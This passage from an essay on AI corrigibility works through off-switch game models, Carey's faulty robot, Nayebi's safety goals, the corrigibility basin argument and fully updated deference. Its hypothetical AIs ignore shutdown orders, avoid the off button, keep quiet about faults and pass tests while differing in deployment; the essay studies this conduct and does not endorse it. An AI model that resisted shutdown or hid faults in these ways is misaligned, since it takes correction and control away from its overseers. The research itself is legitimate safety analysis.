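Here r is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its utility, and c is the probability that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's choices depend on the utility, and the second is what it would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. Waiting is therefore better if the robot is uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

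Designers cannot secure deference just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Justified uncertainty also shrinks as the robot learns, which gives it less and less reason to defer. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

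### A sign error that no order can correct

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot learns a person's goal while working for them. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's utility are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer has made a mistake.

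In Carey's first scenario, the person's goal depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the person knows θ. A risky action has a true reward of 2 − 52θ, and a safe action has a reward of 1. The robot has the correct formula in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error has changed it to 2 + 52θ.

| | Risky action if θ = 0 | Risky action if θ = 1 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
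| True reward | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Reward according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The person orders one of the two actions, then the robot decides what to do. A robot with the correct formula can infer θ from the order. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the order, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. There is a 10% × 50% = 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50. This lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the expected reward is at most −1.05, and the person would do better without the robot.

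No order can correct the faulty robot. It assumes that the person gives the best order, except for a random choice less than 1% of the time. According to its formula, the risky action is best for both values of θ. It therefore treats an order to take the safe action as a random slip, which is equally probable under both values, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the robot's odds do not change. If the robot learned that θ is 1, it would prefer the risky action even more strongly, because it would then expect a reward of 54. Its hypothesis space contains both values of θ but no hypothesis in which the risky action does harm.

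An off switch does not help by itself. Carey lets the person order a shutdown, which gives a reward of 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the damage occurs. The faulty robot expects a reward of at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that takes the risky one. The reward is then 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an expected reward of 0.9.

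However, hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. The faulty robot has a reason to avoid them, because it expects the person to sometimes press the button by mistake. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even the correct robot shut itself down instead of doing its task. A reward equal to the value the robot expects from continuing makes it almost indifferent between the two, so a trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's parts, is enough to make it avoid the button.

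Carey chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't estimates of how often real systems would have such errors. But an off switch is meant for cases where the designers have made a mistake, and a guarantee that holds only if the reward function and prior are correct does not cover those cases.

### Missing features

Leaving out something that people care about is a more likely mistake than getting a sign wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them how much weight the person gives to various features of the outcomes. The robot then takes the action it estimates is best, even if the person ordered something else. If its model is correct and its estimate is the posterior mean, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's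 mistakes.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner with slow, medium and fast settings might order the medium setting because she wants the job done quickly but finds the fast setting too loud. If the robot's only feature is speed, any positive weight makes "fast" best and any negative weight makes "slow" best. No weight makes "medium" better than both, so the robot overrules her however often she repeats the order. If the robot also considers noise, some combinations of weights make "medium" best, and it can learn them.

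In this study, a robot with extra features still did better than a blindly obedient one, but a robot with missing features could do worse. The practical lesson is to include more features than seem necessary, which for a Bayesian means using a wider prior, though this can't help with features that nobody has thought of.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot is missing a feature. Suppose the robot ignores its prior and uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. If the size of the weights is reasonably limited, the robot obeys the first order it receives whenever any of its hypotheses makes that order best. A robot that would disobey the first order is therefore probably missing a feature and should defer. Carey describes a related scheme of theirs in which the robot obeys for a fixed period and then checks how well its model predicted the orders. If the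 predictions were poor, it defers from then on.

Carey objects that the missing distinction can also corrupt this check. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad action as the same action, and performs the bad one whenever it chooses for itself. During the trial period, the person keeps ordering the good action. The robot records each order as the one action it recognizes, so its predictions look perfect and it passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down once it acts on its own. A model check can reveal a missing hypothesis only if the data still contain the distinction that the hypothesis would explain.

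### Robots that detect a poor fit

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2018) studied robots that people correct by hand, in cases where the robot's hypotheses leave out a feature the person cares about. In one example, a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot's hypotheses cover features such as its distance from the table, but none involves people. A standard learner would treat the push as evidence about the table and change its behaviour in a way she did not intend.

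Most methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour assume that people act approximately optimally for some goal in the robot's hypothesis space, with a fixed amount of random error. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed a general remedy, which is to estimate the amount of error along with the goal. If every hypothesis explains the person's behaviour only as a large error, the robot's "situational confidence" falls and it learns less from that behaviour.

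Suppose a robot can move a cup along a low, middle or high path. Under one hypothesis about a person's goal, the costs of these paths are 0, 1 and 2, and under the other they are 2, 1 and 0. The robot assumes that the person chooses a path with probability proportional to e^(−b × cost), where b measures how closely she follows her goal. Under both hypotheses, the probability that she chooses the middle path is about 0.7% at b = 5 and one third at b = 0, where she chooses at random. Each time she chooses the middle path, the odds between the two goals therefore stay the same, but the odds for b = 0 over b = 5 rise by a factor of about 50. If the robot gives b = 0 a prior probability of 1% and b = 5 the other 99%, the probability of b = 0 rises to about 33% after one such choice and 96% after two.

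This is ordinary Bayesian updating. The hypothesis that the person acts at random is a rough substitute for "none of the above", but it makes definite predictions. Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm, using both full demonstrations and physical corrections. They acknowledge that they tested only motion-planning tasks with few features. In a richer hypothesis space, any single correction may also fit some hypothesis fairly well as a small error, so the robot would need many varied corrections to tell that no hypothesis explains them all.

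The substitute hypothesis, that the woman pushes the arm at random, is also false, because she knows exactly what she wants. This may be harmless if the only effect is that the robot does not learn from the push. But in the off-switch game, a robot that believes the person acts at random loses its reason to wait. So the inference that keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson about tables could also lead it to ignore its off switch. When no hypothesis explains a correction, it is safer for the robot to conclude that its model is incomplete and obey, as Milli and colleagues recommend.

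### Neth's critique and later work

Deference can also break down when the robot's prior includes the truth. The first of Neth's two reasons is that an AI might not value information. The off-switch theorem resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update by conditioning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should allow for errors in its own updating. Neth argues that any positive probability of such an error makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

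The second reason is that the person's answer may be misleading. Suppose Rob now considers every utility between −10 and 90 equally likely. There is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, with an average utility of 45, and a 10% chance that she would dislike it, with an average of −5. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

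This is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%, so an error rate of 2% is enough to make Rob book without asking. Even if Rob heard Alice refuse, it would still expect to gain by booking. It would be about 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel, but a 16% chance of gaining 45 outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5.

How much error Rob tolerates in Alice's answers depends heavily on its prior. With the first prior, which ranged from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so Rob would still ask even if 30% of her answers were wrong. Neth accepts the reply that Rob is right to trust its own judgement when it has good reason to be confident, provided its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. This objection seems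 to refute the claim that uncertainty alone guarantees deference, though it leaves open how often a well-designed system would refuse to defer.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the conditions for the result: the robot's uncertainty must be calibrated, it must regard the person's interventions as sufficiently rational, and it must have no other source of the same information. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs there and then decide for itself, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised. In 2025, Garber and colleagues showed that when the robot and the person have different information, telling the person more can make the robot less willing to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's messages as statements of preference about an underlying decision, so the robot is uncertain because it has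 to learn those preferences.

Some proposals try to make an AI deferential through the structure of its preferences. *The Veto Variable* describes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent has incomplete preferences and is neutral between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every option and requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences among the other options be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so that no expected benefit from a task could justify resisting shutdown.

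### Nayebi's separate safety goals

Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and that the system should have no incentive to remove it. This should hold even if the prior, the reward function or the list of available actions is wrong. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) is one attempt to provide such a guarantee. Nayebi gives the AI five separate goals, in decreasing order of weight:

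- to wait for permission before acting
- to leave the off switch as accessible as it would otherwise be
- to say only true things
- to avoid irreversible effects
- to do its task

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five, but the gaps between the weights are so large that no gain on the task can compensate for a loss on the others. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and suppose that the task reward always lies between −B and B. One of the conditions is then

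α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

This scheme would stop Carey's faulty robot. The robot's rewards never exceed 54 in size, so B can be 54, and the weights can be 500, 400, 300, 250 and 1. Waiting for permission scores +1 on the first goal and acting without it scores −1, a difference of 1,000 after weighting. Acting could gain at most 600 from the third goal, 250 from the fourth and 108 from the fifth, or 958 in total. The robot therefore waits, even though it expects to gain 54 from an action that would really lose 50. Nayebi's theorem for a single decision requires the task reward to be bounded but doesn't require it to be correct, so the theorem also covers a robot with missing features.

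The guarantee now depends on the other four goals, so the robot must correctly identify what counts as asking permission, interfering with the switch, lying or causing irreversible effects. Carey's robot that treats two different actions as one could still fail. Nayebi's version for learned goals limits the probability of failure in proportion to the learning error, but that error is the largest in any possible situation, including ones that never arose in training. In the example above, the first goal has a margin of only 42 points. If the robot scored acting without permission as −0.9 instead of −1, it would lose 50 points of its advantage from waiting, and in the worst case it would act.

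The theorem for repeated decisions has a much stricter condition. Let γ be the discount factor, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score possible in one round. The smallest margin is less than α₄, while the largest total is more than 4α₄, because the first four weights are each at least α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, or equivalently if γ is below 1/9. The theorem does not cover the long-term planners that cause the most concern, because their discount factors are far above 1/9.

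Accepting shutdown also does not ensure that the AI does any good. Nayebi proves that accepting shutdown and doing good are logically independent, and adds two assumptions to guarantee a benefit from a single decision. The overseer must switch the AI off whenever its action has a lower expected utility than shutdown, and an immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average. No program can determine in general whether an AI rewritten by an attacker will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi also says that the scheme is not a ready-to-use solution for current language models. It comes closer to what Carey asked for than the off-switch game does, because an error in the task reward no longer removes the incentive to defer, but it assumes that the safety goals are already specified correctly.

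### Transformers trained on a limited set of tasks

All the robots so far have had an explicit list of hypotheses. A neural network has no such list, but in some settings researchers can compare its behaviour with that of a Bayesian learner. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Xie and colleagues had proposed that the network does this by Bayesian inference, with a prior over the tasks it met in training. If they were right, a network could never learn in context a task that its training had excluded.

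Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this on a problem whose ideal answers they could calculate. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random inputs and their weighted sum plus noise of variance 0.25, and had to predict the sum for each new set of inputs. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a normal distribution, trained a network only on those, then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution. The training set was always 128 million sequences, or two million per task for 64 tasks and about 3,900 per task for 32,768.

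They compared the network with two Bayesian learners. The narrow learner gives equal prior probability to each of the M training tasks and zero to all other tasks. The broad learner has a normal prior over all possible tasks, and it makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks estimates towards zero.

Suppose each task has a single weight, which is 1 or 3 in the training tasks and 1.8 in the new task, and every input is 1. If the observed outputs average 1.8, each example multiplies the narrow learner's odds for 1 over 3 by about 5. Its estimate is 1.34 after one example and almost exactly 1 after ten. More evidence moves it away from the true weight and toward 1, the closest hypothesis it has, as Berk's theorem predicts. The broad learner's estimate is 1.44 after one example and 1.76 after ten.

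With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the narrow learner. It was nearly optimal on its training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved from the narrow learner's towards the broad learner's. With 32,768 tasks, it did about as well on new tasks as the broad learner, while the narrow learner was still much worse. This is surprising because the narrow learner makes the best possible predictions on the training tasks, so training rewarded the transformer for matching it. The transformer lost some accuracy on those tasks but became able to solve others.

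Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more examples of each training task. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this made the network more like the narrow learner, but above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it made the network more like the broad learner. They concluded that the network switches from one method to the other at the threshold, and that the switch would become sharp with unlimited examples of each task.

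Raventós and colleagues found evidence against two possible explanations. The first is that the network was undertrained, but training a smaller network for four times as long did not move its threshold, which was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The second is that the network stored the training tasks imprecisely, which would spread its prior out around them. To test this, they built a Bayesian learner with a prior blurred in this way and chose the amount of blurring that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

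The threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as the number of weights per task rose from 8 to 32, a modest increase, since the range of possible tasks grows much faster. Weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Among small networks, larger ones had higher thresholds.

### What training data reveal about a network's prior

These results indicate that a network can learn a task from a prompt even if no training example involved that task. The narrow learner cannot do this, however many training tasks it has, because it gives every other task probability zero. The transformer avoided this limit because its training did not turn it into the narrow learner. By a rough calculation, even with 32,768 training tasks, the nearest one to a typical new task differs from it by about a third of the new task's overall size, so the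 transformer was not just reusing a near-copy of a training task.

A diverse training set does not necessarily give a network an unlimited hypothesis space. Above the threshold, the transformer's predictions matched those of a Bayesian learner with a broader prior that was still certain every task is a weighted sum. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the network learned the ideal method for that distribution. In both cases it generalized to new tasks, but all of them came from the process that had produced the training tasks. The experiment is therefore not evidence that the network could learn a different kind of task, such as one in which the output depends on the product of two inputs.

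Language models are much harder to analyse in this way. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity, although they suggest that models may solve many language tasks that differ considerably from their training text. A small regression experiment can't settle whether they do, but it does imply that one should test a network on new tasks to find out what it can learn. Neither the list of its training tasks nor the amount of its training data determines this. Below the threshold, more data of the same kind made the network worse at learning new tasks.

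The experiment also concerns a network whose weights are fixed while it reads the prompt. A correction in the prompt gives the network evidence but leaves its effective prior the same, so it may still be unable to learn a hypothesis outside that prior. Further training changes the weights, which can change the effective prior and so how the network interprets every later prompt. Theorems about conditioning neither guarantee nor rule out that training will add the missing hypothesis.

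## Could an AI's first concept of corrigibility exclude the intended one?

Carey's faulty robot could not learn from its orders that the risky action did harm, and it had no wish for anyone to repair it. Some researchers hope that overseers would only have to make an AI roughly corrigible, because it would then want to be repaired and would help them fix its remaining flaws.

### The basin argument

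Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2017 essay. He considered an AI that acts on its overseers' short-term preferences, roughly what they would approve of now, instead of on a theory of what is good for them in the long run. Those preferences include how the AI itself behaves. The overseers want it to turn off when they press the off button, and they don't want it to lie to them. If they are unhappy with how it responds to correction, it must have misjudged their preferences, so it has a reason to correct the mistake.

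Much of the argument is about AIs that help design other AIs. An AI with slightly distorted values will want successors with the same values, so the distortion persists or grows. A roughly corrigible AI will want successors that share its overseers' preferences, including those it doesn't yet understand, because it at least knows that the overseers want its understanding to improve. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) quotes Christiano's comparison of such AIs to walkers at the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. In this comparison, small errors don't matter, so designers only have to get close enough to corrigibility.

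Christiano expected the necessary judgements to be easy, because predicting that people will object to a deception takes much less skill than devising one, and a more capable AI should predict better. He also admitted that some small changes to a mind would leave it no longer tending toward corrigibility, and that an AI which learns corrigibility from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations, as it may with anything else it learns.

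In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Harms did not think corrigibility would emerge by itself from training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences, but expected a basin for a different reason. Harms argued that most goals give an AI a reason to protect them from change. Corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that does not, so an almost-corrigible AI should help its overseers make it more corrigible. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) applied the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, and treated the basin as a hypothesis. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, there were still no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea in practice.

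### The worry in four steps

The basin argument is about what the AI wants, while the theory of misspecified priors is about what a learner can find out. An AI might sincerely want a better understanding of corrigibility and still have no way to reach the intended notion, the one its overseers want it to have. As an argument, the worry is:

1. The AI corrects itself by updating its probabilities over a fixed set of candidate notions of corrigibility.
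2. The intended notion is not in the set.
3. So corrections never bring the AI to the intended notion.
4. The gap that remains matters.

If this is right, corrections would lead the AI to the wrong notion of corrigibility. By Berk's theorem, it would move towards whichever available notion best fits its overseers' verdicts and stay there, growing more confident. The third step follows from the first two because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. Strictly speaking, the intended notion must also lie outside the support of the AI's prior, since otherwise the AI might come arbitrarily close to it.

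The argument is valid, so its strength depends on whether the set is fixed, whether it omits the intended notion, and how much harm the omission does.

### Changing the set from outside

Besides supplying evidence, overseers can retrain the AI, edit its instructions or replace it, and the AI's own rule for updating doesn't limit what they can do. Current systems also have no explicit list of notions. In the task-diversity experiment, a network trained on a sufficiently varied set of tasks gained abilities outside that set. A fixed set of notions may describe an AI fairly well between rounds of training, but it doesn't describe well the AI together with the people who keep changing it.

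This moves the difficulty to the overseers, who have to notice that something is missing and be able to add it. A forum discussion of Christiano's argument uses the analogy of a space probe that engineers on Earth can reprogram by radio. They can replace almost anything on board, even the programming language, as long as each new program can still receive radio commands. After uploading one that can't, they have no way to reprogram the probe again. Similarly, retraining can add a missing notion only while the AI and its developers keep retraining possible.

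Gillen points out that the easiest way to get rid of a bad behaviour is to add examples of it to the training data and train against them. This retraining will make the behaviour go away, but the developers can't tell whether it has removed the cause or taught the AI to pass their tests.

A lot depends on how the AI's goal refers to corrigibility. An AI that wants to have whatever disposition its overseers mean by "corrigible" would welcome a notion it cannot yet state, but it would not if its goal were to act on one of the notions in its set. Similarly, someone who has resolved to obey the law, whatever it says, has a reason to check their copy of the statute book for missing pages, while someone who has resolved to obey the twenty rules printed in that copy does not. The basin argument is much stronger for an AI that wants what its overseers mean.

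But that AI needs a method for working out what people mean, and the method could be wrong too. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, includes an exchange about this between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Russell denied that learning human preferences merely moves the problem up a level. He argued that someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number clearly makes progress by writing down an algorithm and proving it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly far simpler than the preferences themselves, but objected that nobody knows such a rule and that an AI with a wrong one would be no more willing to let people change it.

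### Representing a notion and acting on it

An explicit definition of corrigibility can easily leave out the intended notion, as happened in Harms's original proposal. It included a formula for how much power people have, which the AI was to maximize. The formula subtracted a baseline, the value of what happens when people's actions match their real values. In 2025, while working on a toy problem that someone else had suggested, Harms noticed that an AI could raise its score by making those outcomes terrible. In ordinary life people's actions usually do match their values, so the formula rewarded the AI for ruining the world. Harms had warned readers not to trust the mathematics, but none of the researchers who read the work seems to have noticed the error.

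A model that learns from human text is better placed than a formula to represent the intended concept. Human writing contains many examples of good and bad assistants, loyalty and malicious obedience, and it now includes long discussions of corrigibility. It would be surprising if a capable language model could not represent the intended concept at all. In the discussion under Gillen's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that a single sentence can describe the right kind of agent, one that looks after someone's interests and knows that it doesn't fully know what they are. A developer could tell a language model to play that part. He added that such a character is extremely rare in human text, so developers might have to write examples of it.

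If belonging to the set means only that the model can represent the notion, the second premise is therefore probably false for language models. But an AI can represent a notion without acting on it. Gillen illustrates this with a person who seeks the approval of an imagined mentor. If the imagined mentor is crude, the person can easily make excuses and win arguments. If the person imagines the mentor in enough detail to know the mentor's blind spots, they can use that knowledge to avoid everything the mentor would notice and still do things the mentor would reject on reflection.

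An AI's beliefs about what its overseers mean are thus separate from whatever determines its choices. It may be 99% sure that they mean the intended notion of corrigibility and still choose its actions by another. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that developers can train a system to bring about a certain kind of webcam image, but don't know how to make it aim at the actual paperclips in front of the camera. In the same way, training for corrigibility might produce an AI that aims at its overseers' approval.

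It is also unclear whether there is a single intended notion. In 2017, Christiano gave perhaps 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that plays an important part in analysing AI systems. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, adds that the overseers' own preferences may be distorted. They may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, or prefer advisers who confirm what they already think. They may also make innocent mistakes in situations nobody has faced before, such as deciding which changes to their own minds are safe. If the overseers would retract a verdict after more thought, it is unclear whether the intended notion is the one behind the verdict or the one behind the retraction.

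Dai turned this into an objection to the basin argument. For a corrigible AI to be safe in the long run, the AI and its overseers must drift towards good values even if they start with distorted ones, which requires a broad basin around human values as well. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also recover from early errors, so corrigibility loses some of its advantage. One reply to Dai was that the basin may be very narrow in some directions and wide in others, since it is easier to be right about general principles of learning than about particular moral questions, and applying good principles tends to reveal any mistakes in them.

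If the intended notion of corrigibility is indefinite, the claim that the AI's set of notions omits it is weaker, since there may be no single notion to omit. The worry remains, because the set could still omit every notion that the overseers might come to endorse.

### Thirty bits of surprise

If the intended concept of corrigibility is missing from its prior, an exact Bayesian could never add it, but a capable AI would presumably be less rigid. In the discussion under Gillen's post in December 2025, Gillen said that an AI that merely updates on corrections stops being corrigible after some number of updates. Dearnaley called this "simply untrue". He said that if the sun stopped rising in the east, people would change their minds, and after a few more failed sunrises they would change them a great deal.

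One of his arguments fails because it misapplies the martingale property, under which a learner's expected future probability equals its present one. He inferred that the next change is as likely to be a fall as a rise, but the property constrains only the average change. For example, a learner might be 99% sure that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and give the remaining 1% to the coin being fair. It would then think the next toss had only about a 30% chance of lowering its confidence. A probability of zero also has the martingale property, even though it never changes.

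Dearnaley's other argument is much better. He claimed that a good approximate Bayesian that meets about 30 bits of evidence against its view will start looking for a hypothesis it had not considered, rather than just accept that a coincidence has happened. Each bit is a factor of two in the odds, so 30 bits correspond to a coincidence with a chance of about one in a billion. He applied this to shutdown as well, arguing that if an AI thinks it has learned everything about human values and sees people trying to turn it off who seem frightened and not confused, it should suspect a gap in its hypothesis space.

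This is a form of model checking. Competent people do it routinely, so it would be odd to assume that a very capable AI could not. The four-step argument fails for an AI that reasons this way, if the AI notices the 30 bits.

### Two notions and a hundred verdicts

An AI can receive more than 30 bits of evidence against its notion of corrigibility without anything looking wrong. Suppose it considers only two notions:

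- Under notion A, it should stop or change course whenever its overseers tell it to.
- Under notion B, it should finish the task in hand before it accepts a correction.

The intended notion agrees with A about orders but also requires the AI to report its own faults without being asked. The AI's set does not include this notion. The AI knows that overseers make mistakes, so it assumes each verdict has a 10% chance of deviating from the correct notion, independently of the others.

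The overseers now judge the AI's conduct in 100 cases. Ninety involve ordinary orders, and those verdicts all agree with A. In the other ten, the AI found a fault in its own work that nobody had asked about, and it kept quiet. A implies that this was acceptable, but the overseers say each time that the AI should have told them. B conflicts with the same ten verdicts and with 30 of the 90 about orders.

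| | Cases about orders (90) | Cases of unreported faults (10) | All cases (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches with A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatches with B | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Mismatches that the assumed error rate predicts | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Each case in which A matches the verdict and B does not multiplies the odds for A over B by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The 30 such cases multiply the odds by 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, and the other 70 leave them unchanged because the two notions do equally well there. The total number of mismatches is also consistent with A, since ten or more mismatches in 100 cases would occur about 55% of the time if A were correct.

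The problem shows up only if someone sorts the cases by kind. If A were correct, the overseers would have erred in all ten cases about unreported faults, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. That is 33 bits, enough to meet Dearnaley's standard. If the AI's set had contained the intended notion, these ten cases would have multiplied the odds favoring that notion over A by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Even if it had started at a million to one against, it would now be ahead of A by about 3,500 to 1.

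A coincidence of 33 bits is hard to explain by searching alone, even though sorting the data in enough ways will always turn up some strange pattern. If the AI tried 10,000 ways of picking out ten cases, the chance that a correct notion would produce a coincidence this large in any of them is at most about one in a million. The greater difficulty is thinking of the right way to sort. An AI that did not distinguish between having no fault to report and keeping quiet about one could not form the relevant group, much like Carey's robot with two actions that looked the same to it.

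The 33 bits also depend on the assumption that the overseers' mistakes are independent. Suppose the AI assigns a 1% probability to the overseers being confused about this whole kind of case and getting every one wrong. Ten wrong verdicts in a row then have a probability of at least 1%, or less than seven bits of surprise. The AI would conclude that its overseers were confused, and further verdicts of the same kind would make it more certain. It is reasonable to include systematic human error in a model, but doing so can prevent the AI from ever noticing that its own notion is incomplete. Dearnaley's frightened humans count as strong evidence only because he supposes that the AI has investigated whether they are confused and decided that they are not.

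Now suppose that no case of an unreported fault comes up during testing. A and the intended notion then agree on every tested case, so every verdict fits both equally well. The AI and its overseers will find no sign of a difference between the two, however they sort the cases.

### Errors that tests do not reveal

Gillen's main argument is about situations like that of a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. The shipbuilder will soon fix every leak and steering fault, but the customer wants a ship that will survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear, and the lake tests provide little information about that. The lake corresponds to the period when an AI has little power and has not thought much about itself. The storm corresponds to the period after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and thought at length about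 why it does what it does. Gillen expects the process of finding and fixing faults to "run out of fuel", because once the visible faults are gone, further testing reveals nothing about the ones that remain.

Gillen gave his most relevant reply to Dearnaley before Dearnaley brought up the 30 bits. He granted that some nearly aligned AIs would correct themselves, but he thought the important errors were those affecting a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom". This is an aspect of an AI's goals that could turn out in several ways, any of which the AI would be content with after careful reflection. An AI with such an error would have nothing to report to its overseers, because nothing would be wrong by its own standards. After the comment about 30 bits, Gillen only referred Dearnaley to the problem of fully updated deference.

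Gillen's worry is therefore about non-identifiability, and it applies even if no one gives the truth a probability of zero. The learners are the overseers, who are trying to find out from the AI's behaviour which notion of corrigibility it has. If an AI with a different notion would pass all the same tests, the overseers can't use those tests to distinguish the two, and a wider hypothesis space would not help them. Dearnaley mentioned the same limitation when he said that no amount of evidence for Newtonian mechanics counts against relativity if it all comes from situations in which the two theories agree.

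So Dearnaley can be right that a good reasoner responds to a large surprise, while Gillen is right that the surprise may not come until the AI is too powerful to correct. The problem is worse if the AI knows about the tests, since it can choose to behave well in them.

The remedy is a different kind of evidence. Gillen would like developers to see an AI's beliefs and desires directly, and writes that for a Bayesian agent "I want to be able to tell what prior it's using." Better tests can also help with dangers that someone has already thought of. Gillen had mentioned rusted bolts as a weakness that lake tests would miss, and a commenter replied that engineers can corrode bolts in warm seawater for a month and then measure their strength. The equivalent test for an AI would simulate the later situation, but an AI that recognizes the simulation may not behave as it would in the real situation.

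Another commenter asked why there should be no middle stage, in which the AI has begun to run into a problem but still wants to report it. Gillen thought most such changes happen at once, just as people stop endorsing a habit as soon as they see that it works against them. He accepted that some would be gradual. For instance, an AI that defers only while it thinks its overseers know more than it does might notice that this is slowly ceasing to be true, and warn them. The commenter compared the process to losing a religious faith, which often happens in stages, and Gillen agreed that this was a decent comparison. The humans would be like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early and sometimes succeeds.

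This concession seems important because, if many of the hidden errors come to light gradually, an AI that reports them would give its overseers new evidence just when the old tests had stopped being useful. Gillen nevertheless considers the iterative approach "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this estimate on imagining, for several possible AI designs, all the flaws that could pass every test and cause trouble later. He acknowledges that this exercise could overstate the danger, because it rewards thinking up unlikely flaws. Neither his confidence nor the optimists' has much support, because there is so little empirical work on either side.

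### Fully updated deference

The problem Gillen referred Dearnaley to comes from Yudkowsky and MIRI, and concerns what happens when an AI has learned all it expects to learn. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates it with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts to make blue paperclips, its programmers shout and rush for the off switch. It concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and that the other two possibilities are equally likely.

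Suppose that giving people the right product is worth 100 and giving them the wrong one is worth 0. If the AI lets people switch it off, they will pursue their own goals, which it values at 60 whichever hypothesis is true.

| The AI's choice | Value that the AI expects |
|---|---|
| Guess one of the two products | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Accept shutdown | 60 |
| Resist shutdown, find out which product is right, then make it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

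If the AI had to act on what it knows now, it would accept shutdown. This is the hope behind the off-switch game, and it becomes stronger as the number of possibilities grows, because a guess is then less likely to be right. Yudkowsky's objection is that the AI can also keep running and learn more. As long as doing so loses less than 40, it is the AI's best choice, even though people want neither paperclips nor staples. In his reply to Russell, Yudkowsky added that the AI can stop deferring before it is certain, once more evidence is not worth gathering. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to protect itself now.

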